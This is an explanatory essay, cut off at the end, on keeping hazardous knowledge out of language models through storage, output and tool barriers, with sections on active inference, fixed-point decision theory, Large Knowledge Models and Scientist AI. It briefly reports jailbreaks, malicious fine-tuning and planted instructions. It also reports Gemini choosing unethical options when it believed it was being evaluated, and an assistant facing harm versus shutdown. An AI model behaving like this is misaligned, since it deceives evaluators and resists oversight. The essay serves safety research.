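# Separate knowledge stores in AI systems as a barrier against harmful outputs

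## What a language model knows and where the knowledge sits

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It consists of numbers called weights or parameters, and a mid-sized open model has about eight billion of them. After training, the model retains only these weights, with no separate copy or index of the documents. The same arithmetic on the weights produces facts, such as the capital of France, as well as grammar, working code and the tone of a polite letter.

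Some of the information a language model can state would help someone do serious harm. Refusal training, a common safeguard, teaches the model to decline requests for this information but leaves the information in the weights. A different approach would put hazardous information in a knowledge store, meaning any part of a system that holds information and that people can read, edit or remove without changing the rest. The owner could then lock the store, empty it or withhold it from some users. How hard it is to separate the information this way depends on how an ordinary model comes to hold facts.

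### How facts get into the weights

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's weights to raise the probability it gives each token based on all the earlier ones, written p(next token | all earlier tokens). The model learns facts as a by-product, because they help it predict the next token. For example, it is hard to complete "Turin is located in" reliably without some record of where Turin is. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) treats a factual question as a case of p(answer | question). Whatever the model knows takes the form of statistical associations between tokens.

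In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in a small model with 44 million parameters. They invented a population of people, gave each a unique name and six attributes (birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence), and generated biographies by inserting the attributes into varied sentence templates. No attribute follows from any other, so a model that predicts them better than the general statistics allow must have stored something about the individual. Learning went through three phases. The model first picked up the general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Its performance then stalled at the best level possible from those statistics alone, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people. After the stall, the model began to link particular names to particular attributes.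 The researchers found that the network was forming the internal circuits on which recall depends during the stall.

They tested each person's attributes in sentence templates that the model had never seen for that person, to distinguish knowledge from memorization. Memorization is remembering an exact sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of France", whereas knowledge is the information itself, independent of wording. A safeguard that catches particular sentences therefore does little to stop a model from revealing what it knows, because the model can paraphrase the information, put it in another language or give it one step at a time.

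### Why no single weight holds a single fact

Most of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. On the standard account, attention in early layers gathers the pieces of a name, the MLPs work somewhat like a lookup table keyed by that name, and attention in later layers picks out the attribute needed to answer the question. This account does not establish that each fact is stored in one place where a developer could delete it.

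One obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) used small networks and synthetic data to show that this can happen as long as each feature is rare. The directions that represent the features cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere slightly. This interference seldom matters because few features are active at once, but individual neurons stop representing a single thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Switching that neuron off to remove one of these responses damages the others. Rare features are natural candidates for sharing dimensions in this way, and hazardous technical detail is presumably rare in most training text.

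Redundancy is a further obstacle to removing a fact from a model. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, 2,000 prompts each of the form "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At chosen layers, they swapped the model's internal state for Merkel with the state it would have had for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers for the fact. A typical fact needed several layers, on average about six processing steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, often with gaps between them. In 80.1% of cases for LLaMA and 82.7% for Qwen, they also found a different set of layers, mostly deeper, that could produce the answer. They acknowledge that the models may never use these backup routes in normal use, but the routes are still a problem for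 someone who wants to remove a fact.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for single neurons that respond to one person or place however the prompt names it, and found one for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. When they reversed and amplified its signal, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 popular entities, 131 had a neuron that passed this test. The effect was weaker in the other six models, and they do not claim it holds for every entity.

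The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The Obama neuron seems to give access to everything the model stores about Obama. Blocking it hides both his birthplace and his spouse, but may well leave those facts in the weights. Blocking the neuron is also coarser than a safety team would want, because it hides harmless facts along with harmful ones. A cleaner separation may need a network built for that purpose. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed fact-storing MLPs directly from a formula and, as a proof of concept, edited a transformer's facts by swapping one MLP for another.

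### Facts and know-how

So far "knowledge" has meant facts, but much of what makes a capable person dangerous is know-how. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is distinct from knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of an instructor who points to a swimmer and tells you, truthfully, that this is a way you could swim too. You now know a true proposition about how to swim, but you may still be unable to swim. Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge. In an example from *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a tennis player can learn proper serving technique as declarative knowledge, but needs procedural knowledge, which grows with practice, to hit the serve with the right timing. Philosophers dispute where the border between the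 two kinds lies. Intellectualists hold that know-how is itself knowledge of facts, which the knower grasps in a practical way.

Language models draw on their training data differently for facts than for mathematical reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates how strongly each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models relied on a different set of documents for each factual question, and the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of these questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there. Documents that demonstrated a procedure, in formulae or code, each had a slight influence on many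 problems of the same type. The mathematics was simple and the influence scores are approximations, but the pattern suggests that omitting a few documents from training might leave a model without a particular fact but would hardly affect its skills.

Experiments on the weights also suggest that factual recall is partly separate from reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited models to suppress memorized text. The models got worse at recalling facts, but they kept their general logical reasoning and could still find a fact in a passage supplied with the question. Arithmetic also got worse, so the split does not exactly match the usual distinction between knowledge and reasoning. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports, from a set of only 60 questions, that disabling the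 circuits for recall sharply reduced factual accuracy and left reasoning unaffected, and that disabling the reasoning circuits did the reverse. The surviving ability to read facts from a passage is encouraging for designs that move facts into an external memory, a store outside the weights that the model queries while it writes, but it also means that an attacker who has the right document can paste it in.

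### Expert systems: a knowledge base with an engine beside it

Expert systems, an older kind of AI program that came into use in the 1970s, kept their knowledge in a separate store. They gave specialist advice using rules that engineers wrote with the help of human experts. One of the best known, MYCIN, came from Stanford and advised physicians on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by its makers, describes two main parts: a knowledge base, which held facts and associations about the subject, and an inference engine, which applied them. Most of the knowledge took the form of rules such as "if A and B, then C". The engine worked backward. To determine whether C was true, it looked for a rule that concluded C, made that rule's conditions its new goals, and repeated the process until it reached a condition it could ask the physician about.

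In 1974, Bill van Melle tested whether MYCIN's inference engine was free of medical knowledge, as intended. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reports that he replaced the rules about infection with fifteen rules for diagnosing a faulty car horn, taken from a Pontiac service manual, and that the engine's diagnostic procedures still worked. The test also revealed shortcuts in the code, which in places used the word "organism" to mean "cause", so the engine was not entirely free of medicine. The team went on to develop the program without its medical rules, under the name EMYCIN. Without those rules, it could not have prescribed a drug, however a user phrased the question.

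MYCIN's knowledge base mixed facts and know-how in the same rules. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a later account by the system's makers, concedes that putting everything into rules and tables did not separate causal links from heuristics. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes the associations between symptoms and diagnoses as disease models already turned into procedure. This mixing need not matter for a barrier if the whole store is removed together. The bigger drawback was the labour of extracting the rules from experts and writing them down.

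### One stream of text

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model's factual knowledge and its command of language as intertwined, so developers struggle to update one without affecting the other. *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models ordinarily recall and reason without explicitly separating the two in their output. Jin, Luo and colleagues train models to label each step with a special token, which makes the text easier to follow but leaves the knowledge in the weights.

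A language model also acts by producing text. Software around the model can detect text in an agreed format and carry it out as a tool call, which may look something up, run a program or send an email. A system that pursues a task through such calls is called an agent. In Zhao and colleagues' design, for instance, the model writes prose until it produces a special token, then writes a database query, and resumes its prose once the software has inserted the result. A model generates "The clinic opens at nine", "I will book the first appointment" and the command that books it by the same process, one token at a time. Whether a piece of text counts as an assertion, a plan or an act depends largely on what people and software do with it afterwards.

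### Three places for a barrier

A safeguard can act before information reaches the model, as the model produces text, or when that text triggers an action. For example, a stranger might try to get into room 12 of a hotel through its chat assistant, which answers guests' messages and can also unlock doors.

With a barrier at storage, the hotel keeps the door code in a front-desk system that the assistant cannot access. The assistant therefore cannot reveal the code, however the stranger words the request. The rightful guest who has forgotten the code cannot get it from the assistant either and has to walk to the desk. Developers can try to get the same effect in a language model by leaving documents out of training, moving facts into an external memory or confining them to a removable part of the network.

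With a barrier at output, the assistant has the code, and the hotel tries to stop it from stating the code. The hotel might use refusal training or a classifier, which is a separate model that screens messages and blocks those it flags as harmful. The assistant can now help the rightful guest, but it may also help a stranger who poses convincingly as the locksmith. An input that gets past safety training in this way is called a jailbreak.

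With a barrier at the tools, the assistant can still write "open room 12", but the lock responds only after someone at the desk confirms. This protects the door against the assistant's commands, but not against the stranger reading a code off the screen and typing it into the keypad. Much hazardous information is like that code because it is harmful as soon as the wrong person has read it.

### Two attackers, and five questions for any design

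How much a barrier helps depends on the attacker's access to the model. Some attackers can only send prompts through the provider's service. They can try any number of phrasings and paste in any document, but they see only what the service returns. Others have the model's weights, either because the developer published them or because someone stole them. They can run the model on their own machines, without the provider's classifiers and tool checks, and can train it further. Training meant to restore a capability that developers removed or suppressed is called malicious fine-tuning.

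In the hotel example, the first attacker types at the guest's keyboard and the second takes the assistant's computer home. The door code is safe from the second attacker only if the front-desk system was on another machine. In the same way, an external memory protects against someone who has the model's weights only if it is stored apart from them. Even then, the attacker can look for the missing facts elsewhere and train the model on them, though this training may erase other knowledge. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on new people, it quickly lost what it knew about the old ones. Against this attacker, separate storage adds delay and expense, and how much it adds needs to be measured.

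Designs that keep knowledge apart differ too much for a single score to rank them. Five questions make them comparable:

- What does the system still know once the barrier is in place? A model that declines to answer and a model that has no answer can look identical from outside.
- What can each attacker recover, and with how much effort? Results against prompts say little about fine-tuning.
- What do ordinary users lose? Much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, serving medicine or computer security as well as harm, and it may rest on the same facts and skills as harmless knowledge.
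- Can access differ by user, so that a vetted virologist gets answers that an anonymous account does not?
- At what scale did anyone test it? The model that Zucchet and colleagues trained is nearly two hundred times smaller than the ones that Hochman and colleagues examined, and those are themselves small by the standards of commercial systems.

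## Whether beliefs can be kept apart from actions at all

Designs that put knowledge behind a barrier assume that a system can hold a belief without acting on it. Some researchers who study agency doubt that belief and action can be separated. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes perceiving and acting as one process of reducing prediction error. Related work in decision theory, the study of rational choice, treats an action as a belief that comes true because the agent holds it. If these accounts fit language models, a layer of pure knowledge may be impossible, because each of its predictions would also influence the world.

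### One process for perceiving and acting

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed active inference from predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes along only the errors. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explained the theory in a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Suppose a woman predicts that in a few seconds she will be holding a cup of tea, but her hand is empty. She can remove the error by revising her belief to fit the world, which is perception, or by picking up the cup so that the world fits her belief, which is action. According to the theory, the same equations describe perception and action, and similar brain circuits may carry out both.

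An ordinary planner starts with a goal and searches for actions that will reach it. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that an active inference agent instead treats the goal as already reached and infers which actions most probably led there, by computing P(action | goal reached).

According to Kulveit, a system that only reduced prediction error would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. The theory gives it something like wants by adding "fixed priors", beliefs that evidence cannot change. When a person's body temperature drops, her brain keeps expecting the normal temperature, so the error persists until she acts to warm up. She also learns to expect to be wearing a sweater whenever she goes out in the cold, and that expectation works much like a goal.

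Filan raised an objection that philosophers call direction of fit. We should change beliefs that disagree with reality, but when our desires disagree with reality, we try to change reality. Kulveit replied that the brain can infer the likely position of its muscles, given a cup in the hand, in much the same way as it infers what the eyes are about to see. Filan then pointed out that a picture of a cup might satisfy a prediction about what the eyes will see, but looking at the picture is not the same as picking up the cup. The theory therefore still needs some difference between eyes and hands. Using the same mathematics for both does not remove that difference, just as an owner can still disconnect a boiler from its thermostat even if one equation describes the whole heating system.

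The theory is also unsettled. Kulveit considers predictive processing fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but says they disagree about extending it to action. He is unsure whether trying to explain all living systems this way goes too far, and he compares the state of the mathematics to that of quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

### Language models as agents with a slow loop

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue in *Predictive Minds* that a language model is better understood as an unusual active inference agent than as the passive predictor people often describe. Training corresponds to perception, because the model takes in text and is adjusted to predict it better. The model's output corresponds to action. People post it on web pages, carry out plans they asked for, feed it into other software and pick up ideas from it. Each token is a very small action, and together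 these actions change the world that later training text describes.

A model also has no built-in way to tell its own words from anyone else's, because whatever it writes becomes part of the input to its next prediction. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a person who cannot distinguish her own movements from outside forces. On this view, the model also perceives through the single stream of text that carries facts, plans and tool calls.

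Kulveit and colleagues cite an objection to the comparison from Pezzulo and co-authors, who hold that living things learn by acting with a purpose, which gives their knowledge a grounding that a text predictor lacks. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a difference of degree that may mostly disappear.

What language models lacked in 2023, in their view, was a tight feedback loop. A person who moves her hand sees the result at once. Developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and most effects of the old model's output never reached the new one. Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close in three ways, each tighter than the last:

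- Developers train the next model on web text that includes the current model's output.
- Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
- The model learns continuously, with each exchange changing its weights.

They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves and lead them to reduce prediction error by changing the world. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), an earlier post based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, shows how this could happen without the model having anything like a desire. Suppose a model produces an unusually clear explanation of a formula. Many users learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next round of training then rewards whatever computation produced it. The world has moved toward the model's prediction, although nobody gave the model a goal. This part of the argument is speculative,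 as the post acknowledges.

### Whether today's agents have closed the loop

Whether the loop between a model's actions and its predictions is closed depends on which loop one means. Within a single task, agents have closed it. When a coding agent runs a faulty command, the error message comes back within seconds and informs the model's next prediction. Kulveit and colleagues counted web search as a minimal version of this feedback in 2023, and the agents of 2025 and 2026 receive far more of it.

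The weights may still stay the same throughout such a task. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful actions, does change them, but it usually takes place in practice environments before release. Kulveit and colleagues set a stricter test by asking whether actions taken in deployment feed back into training. Published output and saved conversations can become training data, but only after a delay and after a developer has chosen the data, so the weights don't change with every exchange.

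*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) argues most directly that things have changed since 2023. It says current models are gradually coming to resemble control systems, because post-training gives them firm expectations about how they behave and the surrounding software turns their text into actions with visible results. Its main example comes from tests by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial, yet it still chose the unethical option in about a quarter of the cases where it thought it was being evaluated. It was more cautious when it read the scenario as a trap than as a puzzle or a simulation. The post concludes that Gemini was continuing whatever story seemed most coherent. The tests suggest that a model's beliefs about its situation affect what it does, but most theories of agency would predict that too, including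 those that keep beliefs and actions separate.

The change since 2023 also matters for barriers in practice, because an operator can interrupt an agent's fast loop. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* notes that whether the loop is closed depends on the world outside the AI. In 2023 the loop ran mostly through people who read the output and acted on it, which a developer could hardly trace. An agent's fast loop runs through software that its operator controls.

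### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, credits the name and many of the ideas to researcher Scott Garrabrant. The theory covers cases where believing something affects whether it is true. In an example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence improves his chances. The commenter SMK pointed Demski to this example (*All of SMK's Comments + Replies*).

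An ordinary account gives Bob one set of probabilities, which he uses to decide what to do. FixDT gives him a function f instead. For any set of probabilities p that he might adopt, f(p) describes what would happen if he adopted it. Demski then imposes two requirements:

- Bob's probabilities must not refute themselves. He has to settle on a fixed point, where f(p) = p.
- If there are several fixed points, Bob should choose the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the best result on average by his own lights.

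Suppose that Bob's chance of clearing the chasm equals his confidence. Every level of confidence is then accurate, and he should choose certainty. Some beliefs have no stable value, such as Bob's credence (his degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in the statement "Bob's credence in this statement is below one half". If his credence is 0.3, the statement is true and he should raise it to 1. If his credence is 0.8, the statement is false and he should lower it to 0. Demski rules out such cases by requiring f to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point.

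So far Bob needs a separate step to turn his beliefs into movements. Demski removes that step by wiring the motor of an imagined robot directly to the robot's belief about the motor. The motor turns on if the robot is confident enough that it will. Once the robot has settled its probabilities, it has nothing left to decide. The motor is a part of the world that responds to what the robot believes, so actions are no longer a special kind of output.

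Demski doubts that this works, because a robot would have to learn which parts of the world respond to its beliefs, and it sees only what happens, not the probabilities behind it. He concludes that it can probably learn only those fixed points that attract nearby beliefs. A reader's review of the post illustrates this with a motor that turns on with probability f(p) = ½ + ½∛(2p − 1), where p is the robot's credence that it will. A credence of 0.6 produces an actual frequency of about 0.79. If the robot adopts that figure as its credence, the frequency rises to about 0.92, and further updates move it toward 1, so the robot can learn to turn the motor on. If the formula uses a cube instead of a cube root, a credence of 0.6 produces a frequency of 0.504, and the robot's credence drifts toward ½. The reviewer is less worried than Demski about being limited to attracting fixed points, and sketches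 how a robot could find out which of two devices it controls.

In both cases the robot starts with the same belief, and the wiring determines whether the belief works as an action.

Ngo (2026), in *agents as webs of beliefs*, builds on FixDT and tries to include goals in the same framework. He imagines that the nervous system detects the belief "I will move my arm" and then moves the arm, and he calls this the self-predictive model of action. In the standard model, an agent identifies the best action and takes it, but in Ngo's model the agent must also expect to take it. A person who knows what she ought to do may not expect to do it, which would help to explain procrastination. The model would also explain why a former alcoholic might work hard to see himself as a sober person, since that identity makes drinking less likely.

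*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* cites an experiment from another paper, *The Artificial Self*, as some evidence that what a model is told about itself can affect its actions. An AI assistant with an assigned goal had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the description of the assistant's identity in its instructions affected the result about as much as changing the goal. A knowledge store that contained descriptions of the model itself could therefore alter its behaviour, even if every entry were stated as a fact.

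One reader of Ngo's post objected to the definition. The reader takes beliefs to be internal and actions to be all the ways an agent can affect the outside world. On this view, a belief can change the world only through an action. Ngo's arm example seems to need this distinction, because a nervous system has to detect the belief and contract the muscle. Likewise, a person or program has to read a language model's text before it can affect the outside world.

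### The race example

Ngo illustrates goals as beliefs with a runner who may or may not train for a race next month. She starts with a credence of 0.25 that she will train. She gives herself a 0.36 chance of winning if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she does not. Her overall credence in winning has to be the average of those chances, weighted by how likely she is to train:

P(win) = 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12.

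In active inference, a goal is a belief that the agent holds at an artificially high level. Suppose the runner represents her wish to win by fixing that credence at 0.28, while her two estimates of what training does for her stay the same. Writing t for her credence that she will train, the sum now has to come out at 0.28:

0.36t + 0.04(1 − t) = 0.28, which gives t = 0.75.

In this model, her credence that she will train is self-fulfilling, so she becomes three times as likely to train. The last column of the table shows the credences of a runner who is certain to train.

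| The runner's credence | At the start | Winning fixed at 0.28 | Certain to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins if she trains | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Wins if she does not train | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Trains | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Wins | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Ngo himself gives two reasons why fixing a goal this way does not work. A runner who cares only about winning should simply train. The figure of 0.75 reflects how likely she was to train in the first place, which has no bearing on what she ought to do. Active inference gives the same number, since the probability that she trained given that she won is, by Bayes' rule, 0.36 × 0.25 / 0.12 = 0.75. A lazier runner with the same abilities, who started with a credence of only 0.05 in training, would get about 0.32. The method makes her much less likely to train, even though she would gain just as much from it.

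His other objection concerns goals that are out of reach. Even if the runner is certain to train, her chance of winning is only 0.36. If she fixes her credence in winning at 0.5, no amount of training makes her beliefs consistent, so she has to change something else. She might persuade herself that training works better than it does, and that error could spread to her other beliefs. An agent that stored its goals among its facts would corrupt the facts, which is a reason to keep goals out of a knowledge store meant to be reliable.

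Ngo proposes replacing the fixed credence with a "drive", a force that pulls the credence upward. In his terms, evidence "anchors" other beliefs, holding them in place. The runner's experience anchors her estimates of 0.36 and 0.04, so they hardly move. Nothing anchors her credence in training, because any value of it would make itself true. The drive therefore pulls it up, possibly to nearly 1, and her credence in winning stops close to 0.36. Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limit where the drives become vanishingly weak compared with the evidence. He attributes a version of this idea to the researcher known as Davidad.

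The repair partly restores the distinction that the theory was meant to remove. In the limiting case of an ideal agent, the runner's beliefs about training and winning depend only on evidence, and only her self-fulfilling credence responds to what she wants. Ngo says that for any less ideal agent, the difference between a goal and a pure belief is a matter of degree. He also calls the model informal, says he is confused about parts of active inference, and leaves open whether such an agent could get stuck with a poor set of beliefs. His post offers a way of thinking about agents but does not prove that beliefs and actions are inseparable.

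### Why there is no clean line at the output

The argument is strongest for beliefs that a system states to people who will react to them. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs. Some depositors withdraw their money after reading the forecasts, so a forecast can cause or prevent the event it describes. When several forecasts would each prove accurate, even a strictly honest forecaster has to choose between them, and the choice has consequences. The network's policy is to report accurately and, in such cases, to choose the forecast that leads to the fewest bank runs.

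The policy fails when bank runs are an attracting fixed point. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so honest reporters keep raising their numbers, which makes more depositors panic. The executives ask the reporters to cut every forecast by 10%. Demski objects that the published figures would no longer be honest probabilities, and that viewers who notice the cut can add it back.

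Proposals for an AI that answers questions without acting have the same difficulty. One example is Scientist AI, a design for a system that explains the world but pursues no goals. Even without goals, such a system would affect the people who read its answers.

Most hazardous information, however, causes harm more simply, when the wrong person reads and uses it. Instructions for making a toxin work this way, like the hotel's door code, and their accuracy does not depend on a model stating them. Kulveit and colleagues say this is one of the routes by which a model's output changes the world. A barrier at output therefore has to assess the reader as well as the text, because the wording of an accurate paragraph about virology does not show whether someone will use it to teach or to make a weapon.

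### Why the argument leaves storage and tools open

None of this prevents a developer from leaving a belief out altogether. In the race example, suppose the runner doesn't know that training helps, so she gives herself a 0.12 chance of winning whether she trains or not. Her overall credence in winning is still 0.12. Her credence that she trained, given that she won, is now 0.12 × 0.25 / 0.12 = 0.25, the same as before she considered the win. However much she wants to win, she is no more likely to train, because nothing she believes connects the two. A barrier at storage works in this way even if actions are beliefs. It does not remove her wish to win, and it lasts only until she learns that training helps, whether from experience, a book or another person.

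A barrier at the tools also remains possible, because these theories require some part of the world to respond to the agent. In FixDT, that part is the motor. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* defines actions as beliefs that become more likely because the predictor holds them. "I will be hydrated" fits this definition as well as "I will drink a glass of water" does, though only drinking is an action. To tell them apart, the post has to add an actuator, which connects the predictor's beliefs to the world, and count as actions only a minimal set of beliefs through which the others influence the actuator.

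In FixDT, cutting the wire to the robot's motor makes f(p) = 0 for every p, because the motor stays off whatever the robot believes. Demski describes a constant function like this as an ordinary belief, which the agent does not expect to influence the world. With the wire cut, "the motor will turn on" is a mistaken prediction rather than an action. Operators can do the same to a software agent by withholding a tool or requiring a person to approve each command. Some agents also keep a written record of their beliefs, separate from the step that chooses an action, so the operator can inspect it before any command runs.

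Such a check is harder to build if it has to distinguish good commands from bad ones. Demski considers a motor that would correct the robot's choices toward better outcomes, and objects that the motor would then need its own intelligence. In the extreme case, the motor would make the decision itself, and the robot would only supply beliefs. An automatic check on tool calls faces a similar problem, because judging whether an unfamiliar command is safe can take as much knowledge as writing it. A short list of permitted commands avoids this problem but makes the agent less useful.

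A check on tool calls does not cover people who act on what they read, as in the hotel example. In Ngo's example, a candidate's sincere confidence that she will win an election persuades others to help her. A user who carries out a model's plan by hand has the same role as the robot's motor, but the operator cannot disconnect the user. If the plan depends on hazardous information, the remaining option is to keep the model from accessing that information.

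## Proposals for AI that holds knowledge without acting: Large Knowledge Models and Scientist AI

Keeping information from a model would be easier if its knowledge were a separate component. Since 2015, the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed ways to separate knowledge from the program that uses it, most recently under the name Large Knowledge Model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors instead separate knowledge from goals. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals, which leads to a different kind of barrier.

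### A learner with almost nothing in it

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) considers a hard case in which AI systems can rapidly improve one another, nobody understands what is inside them, and people will use them anyway. He suggests having such a system rewrite an AI to be as small as possible while still able to pass tests of learning. Minimum description length (MDL) is a measure of how compactly something can be specified. The small AI is taught before it is tested, so it has to be good at learning and gains little from facts it already had.

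This process, which Drexler calls distillation, removes whatever is bulky and easy to teach. No system can work out the vocabulary of Chinese from general principles, so a compact learner would drop it and learn it later from lessons. The same applies to most of biology, but the learner would keep most of mathematics and logic. Drexler expects detailed plans about the outside world to disappear too, because they must contain facts that the learning tests do not require.

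Developers then teach copies of the nearly empty learner, controlling and recording what each copy reads. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. One copy might become a specialist in hypersonic aircraft without learning about politics or geophysics. A second round of distillation can remove the specialist's ability to learn more, and restarting it from a saved state before each task stops it from accumulating information from the tasks.

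Narrow specialists are of limited use alone, so Drexler combines them. In his engineering example, one specialist talks to the user, another turns the conversation into a physical specification, and others generate and test designs. Good designs go into a catalogue, which serves as a knowledge store for later tasks, so the system gains experience even if every specialist restarts.

Drexler acknowledges that a system may infer things nobody taught it, and he thinks the extent of such inference may be extraordinarily hard to judge for informal knowledge of the world. He also concedes that safe specialized systems can combine to form an unsafe one. The method is harder to apply to hazardous information because it works best when the task and the danger belong to different subjects. A system can design aircraft without knowing about politics, but to design vaccines it needs virology, which is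 also the source of the danger.

### Large Knowledge Models

Drexler's 2021 report *QNRs: Toward Language for Intelligent Machines* describes a form that stored knowledge could take. Neural networks represent the meaning of a word or passage as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. In quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), vectors replace words, and a graph linking the vectors replaces grammar. Machines could use QNRs to record and share knowledge, gradually building something like a library.

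*Large Knowledge Models*, an essay that Drexler updated in July 2025, imagines such a library covering all public information. It would work roughly as follows:

1. AI models translate documents into vectors and save them in a database as separate entries, each labelled with its source.
2. Models compare the entries, record where sources agree or conflict, and add conclusions that users can trace back to the evidence.
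3. A language model looks up the relevant entries, a form of retrieval, and explains them to the user.

Drexler prefers vectors to text because a model has to reconstruct a text's meaning each time it reads the text, and loses some meaning each time it writes the result down. Separate entries are also easier to change than knowledge in the weights. According to Drexler, operators could add, update or remove entries without retraining or interfering with the rest.

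Deleting an entry may still not remove the information. Suppose the store holds a train's departure time and the length of its journey, and a model has added the arrival time. If an operator deletes the departure time, anyone can recover it by subtraction. The source labels let the operator find and delete conclusions that rest on a deleted entry, but they do not help with facts that the remaining entries imply and no model has written down yet.

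The language model in the last step also has knowledge in its own weights. Drexler wants the store to reduce reliance on this memory, which he considers faulty and opaque. But with an ordinary language model, an operator could delete every entry about a toxin without affecting the model's own recall of it. The nearly empty learner from Drexler's 2015 report would suit this step better.

Drexler mainly wants to spread knowledge, and he wants the library to be accessible to everyone. He concedes that better knowledge can also accelerate technologies of "production, job displacement, medicine, and war". He would still bet on better outcomes overall, because rivals who understand their options may find arrangements that benefit them all, such as a shift toward defensive weapons. This argument applies to states that can bargain with one another, not to an individual who wants instructions for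 a weapon and has no interest in bargaining. The design could still allow access control, since Drexler expects many competing stores, some of them private.

Drexler reports no working system, although some of the parts exist. He notes that vector databases can scale to billions of entries and that researchers have compressed text into vectors that language models can use. His proposed system would also combine and refine the entries' contents over the long term.

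### Scientist AI: theories first, then probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers that concern them most, such as escaping human control. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by reporting probabilities.

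Its first component, the world model, proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. It weights each theory by Bayes' rule:

weight of theory ∝ prior probability of theory × P(data | theory).

The prior favours simple theories. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and his co-authors expect this to make theories that contain a hidden agenda less probable, because describing the agenda takes extra bits.

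The second component, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates P(Y | X). Ideally it would average the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. That calculation is too large to do exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly by training on cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, although playing it well takes a large network. The inference machine keeps no memory of earlier questions.

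Scientist AI also has to distinguish what is true from what people say. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it should record that someone wrote the sentence and separately estimate whether it is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make converting text into such records the first stage of the design. An instruction hidden in a web page would then become a record that someone wrote an instruction, and they expect this to give partial protection against attackers who plant such text.

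This design does not store hazardous knowledge where an operator could remove it. The theories are readable statements, but a neural network generates them, and the inference machine's weights encode their consequences. If the training data cover virology, the finished system's knowledge will too. Any barrier has to come from the guardrail, which checks what the system may release or what another AI may do.

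### A blocked action and a permitted one

In the 2025 version of the guardrail, the world model first lists plausible readings of a safety rule, since a rule like "do not harm patients" could mean several things. The inference machine then estimates the chance that a proposed action breaks the rule, and the guardrail blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold.

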